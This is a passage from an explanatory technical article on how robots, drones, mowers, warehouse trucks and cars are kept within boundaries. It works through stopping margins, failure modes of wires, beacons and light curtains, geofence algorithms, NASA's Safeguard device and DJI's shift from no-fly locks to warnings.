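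The third is the braking distance. If the machine slows at a constant rate a, it needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v/2 × v/a, or v²/(2a). Altogether:

margin = e + v × t + v²/(2a)

Three illustrative machines give very different results:

| | Warehouse vehicle | Drone | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error, e | 0.05 m | 5 m | 0.5 m |
| Speed, v | 1.5 m/s | 15 m/s | 29 m/s |
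| Reaction time, t | 0.3 s | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Braking deceleration, a | 1 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Reaction distance | 0.45 m | 15 m | 14.5 m |
| Braking distance | 1.13 m | 37.5 m | 105.1 m |
| **Margin** | **1.6 m** | **57.5 m** | **120 m** |

The car is travelling at about 65 miles per hour, and braking accounts for nearly 90% of its margin. Better localisation would hardly shorten the margin, and halving the reaction time would save only about 7 metres. Halving the speed would cut the margin from 120 to 34 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

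For the drone, the five metres allowed for satellite positioning and other errors matter more. Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, tells drone operators to consider the accuracy of the navigation system, the drone's deviation from its intended path and errors in the map. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which is based on guidance from Germany's aviation authority, adds up three position errors, a reaction distance and a braking distance, so its formula has the same form as the one above. It calculates the braking distance as

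v²/(2 × 9.81 × tan φ)

where φ is the angle by which the drone leans back to slow down. The thrust has to keep holding the drone up, and leaning back by φ adds a horizontal force that slows it at 9.81 × tan φ. The 3 m/s² in the table corresponds to an angle of about 17 degrees. A fixed-wing drone has to turn away instead of braking, which is why the UK CAA says its turn radius may partly determine the extra space it needs. At the same angle of tilt, the turn radius is twice the braking distance of a drone with rotors.

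Each value in the formula should be close to the worst case. If 5 metres is the drone's typical error, the true error will often be larger. The braking deceleration should be what the machine can achieve with a full load on a wet floor or road. If the car can brake at only 2 m/s², its margin rises to 225 metres.

A trial can check the calculation. In *CALM* (2026), seated participants pressed a button to stop a humanoid robot coming towards them at 0.4 m/s, and the researchers measured the distance only once it had stopped. That distance included the effects of the person's decision time, communication delay, braking, and errors in control and localisation. Someone setting a boundary needs this kind of total, although the paper acknowledges that it is a poor measure of when people decide to stop a robot. The result applies only at the speed tested. The warehouse vehicle, for example, needs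 1.6 metres at 1.5 m/s but about 5.5 metres at 3 m/s.

### How far away the car must recognise a cone

If a car has to stop before a boundary marked by a cone, it must have a usable view of the cone from at least 120 metres away, about four seconds before it would get there. At that distance, a cone 70 centimetres tall spans a third of a degree. If a lidar's rows of beams are 0.2 degrees apart, only one or two rows will hit the cone. In the image from a camera with 30 pixels per degree, the cone would be 10 pixels high. The software has to recognise the cone and work out which lane it closes from this data.

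The half-second reaction time assumes that the software identifies the marker almost immediately. If it needs one more second of images, the car travels another 29 metres, and the required distance rises to about 149 metres.

Suppose the car recognises the cone only at 80 metres. After subtracting the localisation error and the reaction distance, it has 65 metres left to brake. Its speed at the cone is then

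√(29² − 2 × 4 × 65) = √321 ≈ 18 m/s

or about 40 miles per hour. Braking at 6.5 m/s² would stop it in time. Many cars can do that on a dry road, but it is an emergency stop, and the driver behind may not react fast enough. The car could also change lanes if the next one is open and clear.

Solving the same formula for speed gives the fastest a car can travel and still stop within the distance at which it recognises cones. If that distance is 80 metres and the car brakes at 4 m/s², the limit is about 23 m/s, or 52 miles per hour. An operator who doesn't know the recognition distance at night or in rain can't calculate a safe speed for those conditions.

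### Control barrier functions

The margin determines when a machine must begin to react. A control barrier function uses the same condition to limit how hard the machine may accelerate, or set how hard it must brake, at every moment.

Take the warehouse vehicle, and assume for simplicity that its brakes act instantly. Let s be its estimated distance to the boundary and define

h = s − e − v²/(2a)

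Here h is the distance to the boundary minus the margin, which is the room the vehicle has to spare. The vehicle can stop in time as long as h is zero or more, so the task is to keep h from becoming negative.

Let u be the vehicle's acceleration, negative when it brakes. The distance s shrinks at rate v, and the braking distance changes at rate v × u/a, so h changes at the rate

−v − v × u/a

The control barrier condition requires this rate never to be less than −k × h, where k is a constant the designer chooses. With k = 1 per second, h may shrink by one metre per second when it is one metre, by ten centimetres per second when it is ten centimetres, and not at all when it is zero. If h starts at zero or above, it can approach zero but never go below it. The condition therefore guarantees the temporal logic formula G (h ≥ 0), which means that the vehicle never enters.

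Solving for the acceleration gives

u ≤ a × (k × h/v − 1)

For the warehouse vehicle at 1.5 m/s, with k = 1, the limits are:

| Distance to the boundary | Room to spare, h | What the vehicle may do |
|---|---|---|
| 4.18 m | 3 m | Accelerate at up to 1 m/s² |
| 2.68 m | 1.5 m | Hold its speed |
| 1.93 m | 0.75 m | Brake at 0.5 m/s² or harder |
| 1.18 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 1 m/s² |

The planner can propose any acceleration, and a small program reduces it to the limit whenever it is too high. The vehicle slows gradually instead of driving at full speed to the last possible point and then braking hard. A larger k lets it hold its speed for longer. With k = 3, it would have to start slowing about 1.7 metres from the boundary instead of 2.7. Only speed towards the boundary counts, so a vehicle driving along an aisle parallel to the boundary doesn't have to slow down.

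The guarantee holds only if the assumptions are true. On an oily floor the real deceleration may be below 1 m/s², so h can be negative when the software calculates that it is positive. The designer also has to include the vehicle's reaction delay. The method can't make up for a marker that the machine detects too late. For the car that recognises a cone at 80 metres but needs a margin of 120, h is already −40 metres when it recognises the cone.

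### How people draw boundaries for home robots

The calculation so far starts from a known boundary position. In a home, the owner has to specify that position, usually without any knowledge of robotics. Sprute and colleagues call a boundary that exists only in a robot's map a virtual border, and they have tested several ways for people to create one. They consider sketching the border on the robot's map inaccurate because people struggle to match points on the map with points on a bare floor.

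*A Framework for Interactive Teaching of Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots* (Sprute, Rasch and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version. The user holds a cube with printed markers in front of the robot's camera and leads the robot along the border while it records its path. The user then indicates which side is off limits. The drawback is that the robot has to drive the whole length of the border. It took from 59 seconds for a 4-metre border to 176 seconds for a 13-metre one.

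*This Far, No Further* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) replaced the cube with a laser pointer, and the robot follows its red spot across the floor. *Virtual Borders* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) then did without the robot. The user points a tablet with a depth camera at the floor and selects the corners of the area, and the screen shows the border over the live picture.

Fifteen people aged 16 to 56, with little or no knowledge of robotics, used each of the three methods in random order to exclude a 2 by 1.25 metre carpet. In a separate experiment, one practised user, a 26-year-old man, drew ten borders between 4 and 13 metres long, five times with each method. The researchers measured accuracy with the Jaccard index, which divides the area shared by the drawn and correct shapes by the total area they cover together, so a perfect drawing scores 100%.

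| Method | 15 first-time users | | One practised user | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Accuracy | Time | Accuracy | Time |
| Marker cube | 65.5% | 129 s | 86.6% | 85 s |
| Laser pointer | 66.4% | 112 s | 84.6% | 79 s |
| Tablet | 68.5% | 40 s | 85.3% | 27 s |

The tablet was about three times as fast, but the differences in accuracy between the methods were not significant. Sprute and colleagues attribute the practised user's better accuracy to experience. That is plausible, but he also drew different shapes and had small marks on the floor to guide him, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference came from practice.

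For this carpet, an accuracy of 68.5% is equivalent to drawing the border about 16 centimetres too far out on every side, or about 13 centimetres too far in. The index gives both errors the same score, although the first only leaves some floor uncleaned, while the second lets the robot onto the carpet. Either error is about three times the 5 centimetres allowed for the warehouse vehicle's localisation. The margin has to allow for this error too, just as drone operators allow for errors in the map.

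The first paper reported a much better figure for the marker cube, 97.9%, because it counted every correct map cell, including all the floor far from the border. In a 6.1 by 3.5 metre room, the carpet border drawn 16 centimetres too far out would score about 95% on that measure. Sprute and colleagues later recalculated the result without the rest of the room and got 86.6%.

In the smart-home study, Sprute and colleagues added three ceiling cameras, a screen showing the map, and voice commands, which a hidden person carried out. Another group of 15 people used a laser pointer with and without this equipment to close off a room, exclude a carpet and confine a cleaning robot to a dirty corner. They were 2.2 to 2.8 times faster with the equipment. For the carpet, median accuracy also rose from 78% to 86%. For the room, it was about 97% either way, probably because the border was only a 70-centimetre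 line across an opening, where a small error hardly changes the area behind it.

Eight of the 90 attempts failed outright, all because the user misplaced the point that shows which side of the border is off limits. If the point is on the wrong side, the robot stays in the room it should keep out of, and no margin can correct that. The screen didn't reduce these mistakes, since four of 45 attempts failed with it and four of 45 without it. Some participants noticed the error themselves, but only after the experiment. A robot could catch it earlier by asking a question such as "Should I stay out of the bedroom?" before saving the border.

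## Markers made for the machine's sensors: wires, beams, strips and light curtains

An owner can put down a marker made for the machine's sensors, such as a wire under the grass or a magnetic strip across a doorway, instead of drawing a virtual border. The machine hardly has to interpret such a marker, so most of the risk lies in what the machine does when the marker or the sensor stops working.

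### Permission and prohibition

Some signals permit movement and others forbid it. If the signal disappears, a machine that moves only while it receives a permitting signal stops, but one that stops only when it receives a forbidding signal keeps driving. An observer could not tell the two machines apart while everything works.

An electronic dog fence and a robot mower both use a loop of wire that gives off a weak magnetic signal, but they respond differently when a spade cuts the wire. The dog's collar delivers a shock close to the wire, so once the wire is cut, the collar gives no shock and the dog can walk out. The mower needs the signal everywhere on the lawn, so it stops.

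You can tell whether a marker prohibits or permits by what happens when there is no marker at all. A robots.txt file is a prohibition, because a web crawler that finds none may fetch everything. A mower's boundary wire gives permission, because the mower does not start without it.

Faults in markers that send a keep-out signal also tend to go unnoticed. A mower stops when its boundary wire is cut, so the owner finds it standing on the lawn, but a marker whose keep-out signal has failed looks like a working one until a machine crosses the boundary. Suppose a vacuum robot cleans every day, the beacon guarding one doorway runs out of battery twice a year, and the owner checks the beacon every Sunday. On average, the robot makes three or four unprotected runs per flat battery, or about seven a year.

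### The mower's boundary wire

According to the mower manual page *Installing the Boundary Wire* on ManualsLib, the wire must enclose the work area in one unbroken line, with both ends connected to the charging station. The station sends pulses of current around this loop, which produces a magnetic field that circles the wire. At any moment, the field inside the loop points one way, such as into the ground, and the field just outside points the opposite way.

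Each pulse in the wire changes the magnetic field around it, which induces a voltage pulse in small coils on the mower. When a coil passes over the wire, the field through it reverses and the voltage pulse is inverted (a 180-degree phase change).

That would be useless with an ordinary smooth wave, because an upside-down wave looks like the same wave half a cycle later. One solution is a lopsided pulse, such as a tall spike up followed by a shallow dip. Upside down, it becomes a deep spike down followed by a low hump, so the mower can tell the two apart. If the owner swaps the two ends of the wire at the station, inside and outside are reversed, and the mower treats the lawn as forbidden.

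The signal is faint. At a distance r in metres from a long straight wire carrying I amperes, the field in nanoteslas is

B = 200 × I/r

so half an ampere gives 100 nanoteslas at one metre. The earth's own field is about 500 times stronger, but it is steady, and a stationary coil responds only to change. In the middle of a lawn of 10 by 20 metres, the four sides of the loop together produce about 45 nanoteslas. A dog collar could ignore a signal that weak, but the mower has to detect it, since the signal is its permission to keep mowing. ETSI (2022), the European telecommunications standards body, therefore requires a mower to run for more than 60 seconds in the middle of a test loop without shutting down.

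To protect a flower bed in the middle of the lawn, the owner runs the wire out to the bed, around it, and back along the same path. The two parallel stretches carry current in opposite directions, so their fields nearly cancel and the mower drives over them.

According to Honda, its HRM300 mower uses three such sensors. The owner sets how far a sensor may pass the wire, from 20 to 45 centimetres. When one sensor reaches that distance, the mower stops, reverses and turns until all three read "inside". If all three are outside, the blades and wheels stop and the display shows a message. The same happens if the mower receives no signal, until the signal returns.

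### What the mower standards require

In Europe, the safety standard for robot mowers is EN 50636-2-107:2015. A separate ETSI radio standard, EN 303 447, covers the wire's signal and repeats some of the safety limits. Clause 4.2.2.3 of its current edition, V1.3.1, requires a mower that loses the signal to travel no more than 1 metre and stop its blades within 5 seconds. Both figures come from clause 22.104.2 of the safety standard.

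A mower moving at half a metre per second covers the permitted metre in two seconds. Its blades may keep turning for another three seconds after it stops, so it can still be dangerous while stationary.

The same safety clause limits ordinary overshoot, so a working mower must not cross the boundary by more than its own full length. The marked-up comparison of editions in ETSI's *Short Range Devices (SRD); Inductive loop systems for robotic mowers* (2022) shows that the 2017 radio standard repeated this limit in clause 4.2.2.2. The 2022 edition dropped it, which doesn't by itself change the safety standard.

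An owner can use these limits to work out how much space to leave beyond the wire. If the front of a mower is already 45 centimetres past the wire when the signal fails, and the mower travels the full metre before stopping, the front ends up 1.45 metres outside. Few people leave that much grass between the wire and a pond. Robot mower instructions on another ManualsLib page call for partitions at least 15 centimetres high around areas the mower should never enter, with the wire at least 35 centimetres away on the mower's side. That gap keeps the mower from touching the partition on an ordinary turn, but the partition has to stop the mower if the signal fails while it is crossing the wire.

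The two editions also differ on restarting after a loss of signal. The 2017 edition ruled out an automatic restart, while the 2022 edition distinguishes mowers that can't restart by themselves from mowers that resume when the signal returns. Automatic restart is convenient after a brief overnight power cut, but someone who finds a mower stopped may assume it is broken and reach underneath as the power comes back.

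In clause 6.3.3, ETSI also requires two tests with interference. The interfering field is about as strong as that of a neighbour's wire one metre away carrying half an ampere. In one test, the laboratory switches off the mower's own signal, leaving only the interference, and the mower must detect the loss of its signal and shut down. In the other, the laboratory moves the boundary wire under the mower, no faster than the mower would drive, and the mower must react as its manual describes.

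These tests are sensible because they check whether the mower wrongly accepts somebody else's signal as permission to operate. But the interference is a steady tone, whereas a neighbour's mower sends pulses that may be much more like the right signal. The mower also stays in one place throughout, so the second test covers detection but not braking on a wet slope.

The international safety standard for robot mowers, IEC 60335-2-107, was at edition 2.2 in November 2021. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021) lists revised requirements for the working area and the "perimeter delimiter" in clause 22, and for stopping and restarting in clause 20. CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A3:2021* (2021) aligned the European standard with the major changes up to 2020. IEC's *Electric motor-operated hand-held tools, transportable tools and lawn and garden machinery* (2026) is a draft of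 the replacement standard, numbered 62841-4-12. A buyer who wants to know which boundary limits a mower meets therefore needs to know both the standard and the edition.

### Infrared beams and magnetic strips

A beacon for a vacuum robot stands beside a doorway and shines an infrared beam across it. The light flickers tens of thousands of times a second in a fixed pattern, which lets the robot's receiver tell it from sunlight and television remotes. When the receiver picks up the pattern, the robot turns away.

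The beacon signals that entry is forbidden, so if its battery is flat, nothing stops the robot from driving through the doorway. A dirty lens is harder to notice, because it shortens the beam without switching it off. The intensity of the light falls with the square of distance, so if dust blocks half the light, the range shrinks to about 71% of what it was. A beam that used to reach 3 metres then reaches 2.1, which leaves a gap of 40 centimetres at the far end of a 2.5-metre opening, wide enough for many vacuum robots. Testing the beacon by putting the robot down right in front of it would not reveal the fault.

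A magnetic strip has no battery or lens. The robot carries a magnetic sensor near the floor and turns back when the reading passes a threshold. The field fades within a few centimetres, so the strip has to lie flat without gaps, and a thick rug on top can prevent the sensor from detecting it. If somebody removes the strip to mop the floor and forgets to put it back, the robot can't tell that the area is off limits.

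A failed sensor in the robot is just as hard to notice, since it gives the same reading as a floor with no strip. A designer can reduce this problem by building a small magnet into the charging dock and having the robot check for it before each run. If the robot doesn't detect the magnet, it stays in the dock.

Household robots use signals that prohibit entry because signals that permit it would have to cover everywhere the robot may go, which for a vacuum robot is almost the whole home. Guarding two doorways takes two beacons, which is much less work than laying a wire around the flat. Beacons are reasonable if a crossing means a tangled rug fringe, but a poor choice at the top of a staircase. There, robots generally rely on a downward-facing sensor, which permits movement only while it detects a reflection from the floor.

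### Guide tape and floor codes

Many warehouse vehicles follow a line. Those that follow magnetic guide tape have a row of magnetic sensors across their underside. If there are 16 sensors, one centimetre apart, the reading peaks between the eighth and ninth when the vehicle is centred. If it peaks under the seventh, the vehicle is 1.5 centimetres off the line and steers back. Other systems use a coloured line and an optical sensor, or a wire in the floor.

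People can keep tape-following vehicles out of an area by not laying tape there, provided the designer has programmed the vehicles to stop when they lose the line. A vehicle that stopped at the first missing reading would halt at every scuff, so designers let it coast for a short distance. If the warehouse vehicle from the margin calculation may coast for 20 centimetres, then needs 45 centimetres to react and 113 to brake, it stops almost 1.8 metres past the end of the tape. The tape therefore has to end at least that far before the protected area.

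Floor codes are printed squares, similar to QR codes, stuck to the floor in a grid. A camera under the vehicle reads each square's number and measures how far off-centre the vehicle is and its angle. Between codes, the vehicle estimates its position by counting its wheel turns. If the codes are a metre apart and the wheel count is off by 1%, the estimate is off by about a centimetre at the next code, and reading that code corrects it.

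If a code is torn or dirty, the designer can make the vehicle stop or let it continue to the next code with an error of two centimetres. Both are defensible, but the number of codes it may miss in a row needs a limit. The codes give only the vehicle's position, and the traffic software determines which squares are closed. A vehicle that reads every code correctly will therefore still enter a forbidden aisle if the software's list is wrong.

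### Light curtains

A light curtain consists of two posts. One holds a column of infrared emitters, which flash in rapid succession, and the other holds a matching column of receivers. As long as every flash arrives, the curtain keeps its output on and the machine behind it has power. If a hand or a vehicle blocks a beam, the output switches off and a relay cuts the power, so a light curtain wired this way is a barrier rather than a marker.

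The machine runs only while the sensor detects the beam, so a cut cable, a power failure or a dirty lens stops it just as a hand in the beam would. Dirt on the lens of the vacuum robot's beacon has the opposite effect, because it blocks the signal that keeps the robot out and lets the robot through the doorway.

A machine takes time to stop after its power is cut. If a press takes 0.3 seconds to stop and a hand moves at 2 metres per second, the hand travels 60 centimetres before the press stops. The light curtain has to be at least that far from the press, plus an allowance for how far fingers can reach between the beams before they block one.

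A battery-powered vehicle is harder to stop, because a light curtain across an aisle can't cut its power and has to send it a message instead. If the curtain transmits "stop" when something breaks the beam, a lost message lets the vehicle through. A fail-safe curtain transmits "go" ten times a second while the beam is unbroken, and the vehicle brakes if it receives no message for 0.3 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, that delay adds 45 centimetres to the margin.

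Even a permission signal can fail dangerously if something imitates it. A polished metal surface next to a light curtain can reflect light around a hand, so the receivers still detect an unbroken beam. A relay's contacts can weld together and leave the power on, which is why safety circuits commonly use two relays in series and check both. Some curtains also have a bypass, called muting, that lets pallets through without stopping the line. Extra sensors are supposed to recognise the pallet first, but if the bypass gets stuck on, a person can also pass through without stopping the line.

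### A cut wire, a flat battery and a dirty lens

Sorted by what happens when they fail, the devices fall into two groups:

| Device | Signal | What happens when the marker fails |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary wire | Permission | Cut wire or power cut: the mower stops |
| Guide tape | Permission | Worn or missing tape: the vehicle stops after coasting |
| Floor codes | Permission | Dirty code: the vehicle stops, at once or after a set number of misses |
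| Light curtain | Permission | Cut cable or dirty lens: the machine loses power |
| Infrared beacon | Prohibition | Flat battery or dirty lens: the robot enters |
| Magnetic strip | Prohibition | Strip removed or covered: the robot enters |

Nobody seems to have published how often machines cross boundary wires, beacons, strips or guide tape when they encounter them, so the frequency of these failures in use is largely unknown. Manuals, including the one on ManualsLib, list causes such as metal in the ground but not how common they are.

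Laboratory tests can expose a bad design, but they can't give an owner a failure rate. ETSI specifies interference at five frequencies at most, the signal's own and others at set distances above and below it. A mower that passed once at each of five frequencies could still fail in up to 45% of such trials, at the 95% confidence level.

Light curtains are the exception, because their manufacturers state a rate of dangerous failures per hour, the measure behind the performance levels. They calculate this rate largely from the reliability of the components, so it doesn't account for installation errors such as mounting the curtain too close to the press.

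For the other devices, an owner can ask the manufacturer how often, according to its service records, machines lost the signal and how often they were found outside the boundary. With a permission signal, lost signals should be common and machines found outside should be rare. Lost signals can't be counted for a beacon or a strip, because the robot doesn't register the loss.

### Driverless trucks and restricted zones

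ISO 3691-4 (second edition, June 2023), the standard for driverless industrial trucks, applies the permission principle to the brakes. According to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, a summary by the American standards body ANSI, the brakes should come on automatically if the power supply is interrupted or the truck loses control of its speed or steering. In a common design, springs press the brakes on and an electromagnet holds them off, so the truck can roll only while current flows through the magnet.

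ANSI also reports that the truck must be able to stop within the range at which it detects people. With the deceleration and reaction time used earlier for the warehouse vehicle, a detection range of 4 metres allows a top speed of about 2.5 metres per second. The limit is lower on a slippery floor.

For this reason ISO (2023) covers the building as well as the truck. It counts the guidance means, such as tape or a wire, as part of the truck system, and its Annex A specifies how to prepare the area where the trucks operate. It does not cover trucks guided only by mechanical means such as rails.

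Trucks may go faster in what the standard calls restricted zones, but Pilz, which sells safety equipment, explains that this requires a detailed hazard analysis and additional protective measures. The boundary of such a zone must keep people out and make the truck slow down before it leaves. Slowing from 3 to 1.5 metres per second takes about 3.4 metres of braking plus 0.9 metres of reaction distance, so the signal to slow down has to reach the truck more than 4 metres before the exit.

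It is safer to have the truck drive slowly by default and go faster only while it receives a signal that is absent outside the zone. If a designer instead marked the zone's exit with a "slow" sign on the floor, a truck that missed the sign would drive out among people at full speed.

### Mowers without a wire

Many newer mowers have no boundary wire. They rely on a geofence and estimate their position from satellites, cameras or both.

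Doing without a wire is considerably more convenient, and the owner can move the boundary on a phone. A lawn of 10 by 20 metres needs 60 metres of wire, plus more for every flower bed, and a gardener can cut it while digging.

In exchange, the owner has to accept localisation error. A wire marks the boundary where it lies, and the mower only has to detect which side it is on. A mower that uses satellites can have a strong signal and a position reported as valid but still be wrong by a metre, because buildings and trees reflect and block the signals. A rule that stops the mower when the signal disappears doesn't catch this error, so the mower can cross the boundary while calculating that it is still inside.

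Cameras can catch some of these errors. A mower that recognises grass can stop at a path or a pond even if its position estimate is wrong. Recognising grass doesn't help at an unfenced border between two gardens, because there is grass on both sides.

The buyer of a wireless mower should ask what it does when it loses its position. If it stops, it moves only while it knows where it is, but it will also stop needlessly under every large tree. If it keeps going by counting the turns of its wheels, its error grows with distance. With 2% wheel slip, it is half a metre off after 25 metres. ETSI's interference tests don't cover this, because they apply only to mowers with wire loops.

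The wire can't be laid only along the dangerous side of the lawn, such as the side next to a road, because the current needs a closed loop and the mower needs the signal wherever it mows. A raised edge along that side keeps either kind of mower from crossing.

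## Boundaries stored in maps or sent by radio

A wireless mower, a drone and a driverless taxi can keep to a boundary that exists only as a list of coordinates. Nobody has to lay a wire or set out cones, and an official can close a whole district remotely. The drawback is that the machine has to compare the coordinates with its own estimate of its position instead of sensing the boundary directly, and the coordinates or the estimate can be wrong.

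### From polygon to action

Most geofences are polygons, stored as the coordinates of their corners. A four-sided zone, for example, might be stored as (0, 0), (100, 0), (80, 60) and (20, 60), in metres east and north of a starting point. To check whether a drone is inside, the software can draw a line due east from the drone and count the sides it crosses; the drone is inside if the number is odd.

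If a side runs from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) and the drone is y metres north, the side matters only if one of its ends lies north of y and the other doesn't. It then meets the drone's east-west line at

x = x₁ + (y − y₁) × (x₂ − x₁)/(y₂ − y₁)

The two slanting sides cross the line y = 30 at x = 10 and x = 90. For a drone at (50, 30), only the second crossing lies to the east, so the count is one and the drone is inside. For a drone at (−20, 30), both crossings lie to the east, so the count is two and it is outside.

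Rounding in stored coordinates can shift a boundary. In the common 32-bit format, longitudes around San Francisco come in steps of about 67 centimetres. A 64-bit format cuts the steps to about a billionth of a metre. Confusing two measures of height causes larger errors. Satellite receivers calculate height above a smooth mathematical model of the earth, which in much of western Europe lies 40 to 50 metres below sea level. If a programmer treats this as height above sea level, a drone's ceiling is wrong by that much.

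A machine usually starts estimating its position from satellite signals. Its receiver times radio signals from several satellites, and a timing error of 10 billionths of a second changes the measured distance to a satellite by 3 metres. Near tall buildings, the receiver may pick up a signal that has bounced off a wall, and the longer path makes the satellite seem further away. So robotaxis usually also match their lidar picture to a stored map of the street.

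To react in time, the software has to look ahead by at least the margin, which was 57.5 metres for the drone in the earlier calculation. Besides testing future points, it has to check whether the path between them crosses a side of the polygon. Otherwise, a drone that moves 15 metres between checks could cross a forbidden strip 10 metres wide without any tested point falling inside it.

If it does, the designer has several responses to choose from:

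| Action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Warn the pilot | The pilot can ignore the warning |
| Refuse take-off | A drone can take off outside the zone and fly in |
| Hover | The battery runs down, and the drone still has to land somewhere |
| Land | The ground below may be a road, a lake or the forbidden area |
| Cut the power | The drone falls on whatever is underneath |

### Position errors, old maps and lost links

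Suppose a machine's position error across the boundary follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the machine stops when its estimated position reaches a buffer line some distance before the boundary. The chance that it has really crossed depends on the buffer:

| Buffer | Chance that the machine is over the boundary |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 3 metres | 16% |
| 6 metres | 2.3% |
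| 9 metres | 0.13% |

Reflected signals make large errors more common than they would be under the bell curve. A wide buffer can also close roads that should stay open. If a road runs 5 metres outside the zone, a 9-metre buffer closes it too, and every car on it makes a false stop or a detour. No buffer helps where a freeway runs above a city street, because both have the same coordinates on a flat map. A car on one level can then obey a closure meant for the other.

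An outdated map can cause a machine to enter a new restricted zone or stay out of one that has ended. A machine that downloads its map every night will miss a closure that lasts from noon to 6 p.m.

As with wires and beacons, missing data do less harm if the map lists where the machine may go rather than where it may not. California requires robotaxis to have a permitted area. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside the area it has declared. Temporary closures inside that area still work by marking where the vehicles may not go.

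A lost radio link matters most for temporary closures. A car that misses the closing message drives into the closed area, and one that misses only the reopening message keeps making detours. If a company sends a closure to 800 cars and 99% receive it, eight don't. If every car has to confirm receipt, the company can identify those eight and send the message again. Resending helps when interference is brief, but a car in an underground garage may miss the repeats too and come out ten minutes later with the old map.

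Article 3.8 requires the company to monitor the link continuously and use a redundant network. The company must also state what the vehicle can do if the link fails, but it can choose the response. A cautious company could have a car that has been out of contact fetch the current closures before starting a new trip.

### A separate device that enforces the boundary

In an ordinary drone, the autopilot both flies the aircraft and enforces the geofence, so one software fault can send the drone across a boundary and disable the geofence meant to stop it. NASA's Langley Research Center built a separate device, Safeguard, to avoid this. *SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes it as working independently of the rest of the drone. Before the flight, the operator loads the areas the drone must stay inside or keep out of, and its speed and altitude limits.

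During the flight, Safeguard needs no data from the autopilot and no radio link to the ground. It predicts whether the drone is about to break a limit. It can send one signal to warn the autopilot while there is still time to turn, and a second that can end the flight. NASA lists the possible responses as stopping and finding another route, making an emergency landing and, as a last resort, cutting all power.

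A device that can cut a drone's power regardless of the autopilot's commands is a barrier, much like the automatic brakes on British trains. But it has to act early, because a drone without power keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from height H takes √(2H/9.81) seconds. A drone travelling at 15 metres per second would therefore fall for about 4.9 seconds from 120 metres and cover 74 metres. From 30 metres, it would cover 37 metres. Air resistance shortens these distances and a tailwind lengthens them. Safeguard must also allow for its own position error.

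The prototype weighs about a pound (450 grams), according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs. A large delivery drone can carry that, but the many consumer drones that weigh less than 250 grams cannot.

### What the proofs cover

Tech Briefs also reports that NASA formally verified Safeguard's functions to guarantee that it detects possible boundary violations. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or algorithm meets its specification, usually with software that checks every step. The proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including cases that nobody tested.

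PolyCARP, a library of polygon algorithms from the same NASA centre, shows what such a proof involves. Its algorithms determine whether a point is inside a polygon, including a moving one such as one around a storm, and whether a planned path will enter it. The researchers proved properties of these algorithms in PVS, a program for checking proofs. They used the winding number for the inside-or-outside test. This number counts how many times the boundary goes around the point, and is zero if the point is outside a simple polygon.

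The original proofs assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Rounding can make a program take the wrong branch and give a wrong answer even for a point that isn't close to the boundary. Researchers from NASA and partner institutes later produced a version for ordinary computer arithmetic and proved that it either gives the same answer as the exact algorithm or warns that the result is uncertain. A designer can treat that warning as "inside", which makes the test fail-safe.

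These proofs leave several assumptions for others to check. Someone must have entered the right polygon, the position must be accurate to within the stated error, and the processor must be working. A proof about an algorithm also doesn't show that the relay will cut the power or that the drone will fall where the model predicts. If the satellite position is 30 metres off, a perfectly verified program will correctly calculate that the wrong point is outside. Safeguard's independence doesn't remove this risk if the autopilot's receiver and its own are misled by the same reflections. (A deliberately forged signal could also mislead both.)

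NASA engineers verified Safeguard's software to a standard the agency uses for spacecraft, ran many simulated flights with randomly varied conditions, and flew the system on several types of aircraft. In one campaign, they flew it both as a passive payload and with the power cut-off connected, and deliberately ended the flights of two drones to record how they fell. These two cut-offs show that the mechanism can work, but they are far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

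Ancel (2024) describes later flight tests of small drones with a monitor that runs separately from an uncertified autopilot. The monitor assesses risk during the flight and carries out a contingency plan automatically or through the pilot. This addresses the main drawback of cutting a drone's power over a city to keep it out of a forbidden zone, which is that the drone could fall onto a crowded street.

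### DJI's no-fly zones and the case for warnings

Few drones carry a separate enforcement device, so the manufacturer usually decides what a drone does at a boundary. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, began building no-fly zones into its products in 2013. Its drones would not take off near major airports, and they stopped at the edge of a zone if they approached from outside. Pilots could unlock some zones themselves through a verified account, but for the most sensitive ones they had to apply to DJI with proof of permission.

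In January 2025 DJI replaced these hard limits in the United States with warnings based on data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot can now dismiss the warning and take off. DJI began making the same change in Europe a year earlier.

DJI argued that the law makes the operator responsible for a flight, and that regulators now have tools they lacked when the company introduced its zones, such as official digital maps and remote identification, in which a drone broadcasts its identity and position by radio. The old system also stopped some authorized flights. A rescue team with the FAA's permission to fly near an airport could still have to wait for DJI to unlock the drone.

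Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that the change would matter most for pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. A hard limit protects an airport from someone who flies a new drone in a nearby park without knowing about controlled airspace. Neither system stops a determined offender, who can buy another make or modify the software.

How much protection the change removes depends on how many pilots heed a warning. Suppose 1,000 pilots try to take off in a restricted zone, and 50 of them have permission. A hard limit stops all of them, which prevents 950 flights without permission but also blocks the 50 permitted ones. A warning lets those 50 fly. If 90% of the other pilots heed it, 95 still fly without permission, and if only half do, 475 fly. Nobody seems to have published the real proportion, although DJI could measure it by counting how often pilots dismiss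 the warning.

Counts of drone sightings can't show what effect DJI's policy change had. The FAA received roughly 410 reports of drones near US airports in the first quarter of 2025, up from about 325 a year earlier. DJI changed its policy two weeks into that quarter, but drones had also become more common, and a wave of mysterious sightings over New Jersey in late 2024 had made people more likely to report lights in the sky. The reports are also unconfirmed and rarely identify the drone's make. Even a confirmed rise would not show how many of the drones took off from places where DJI used to block them.

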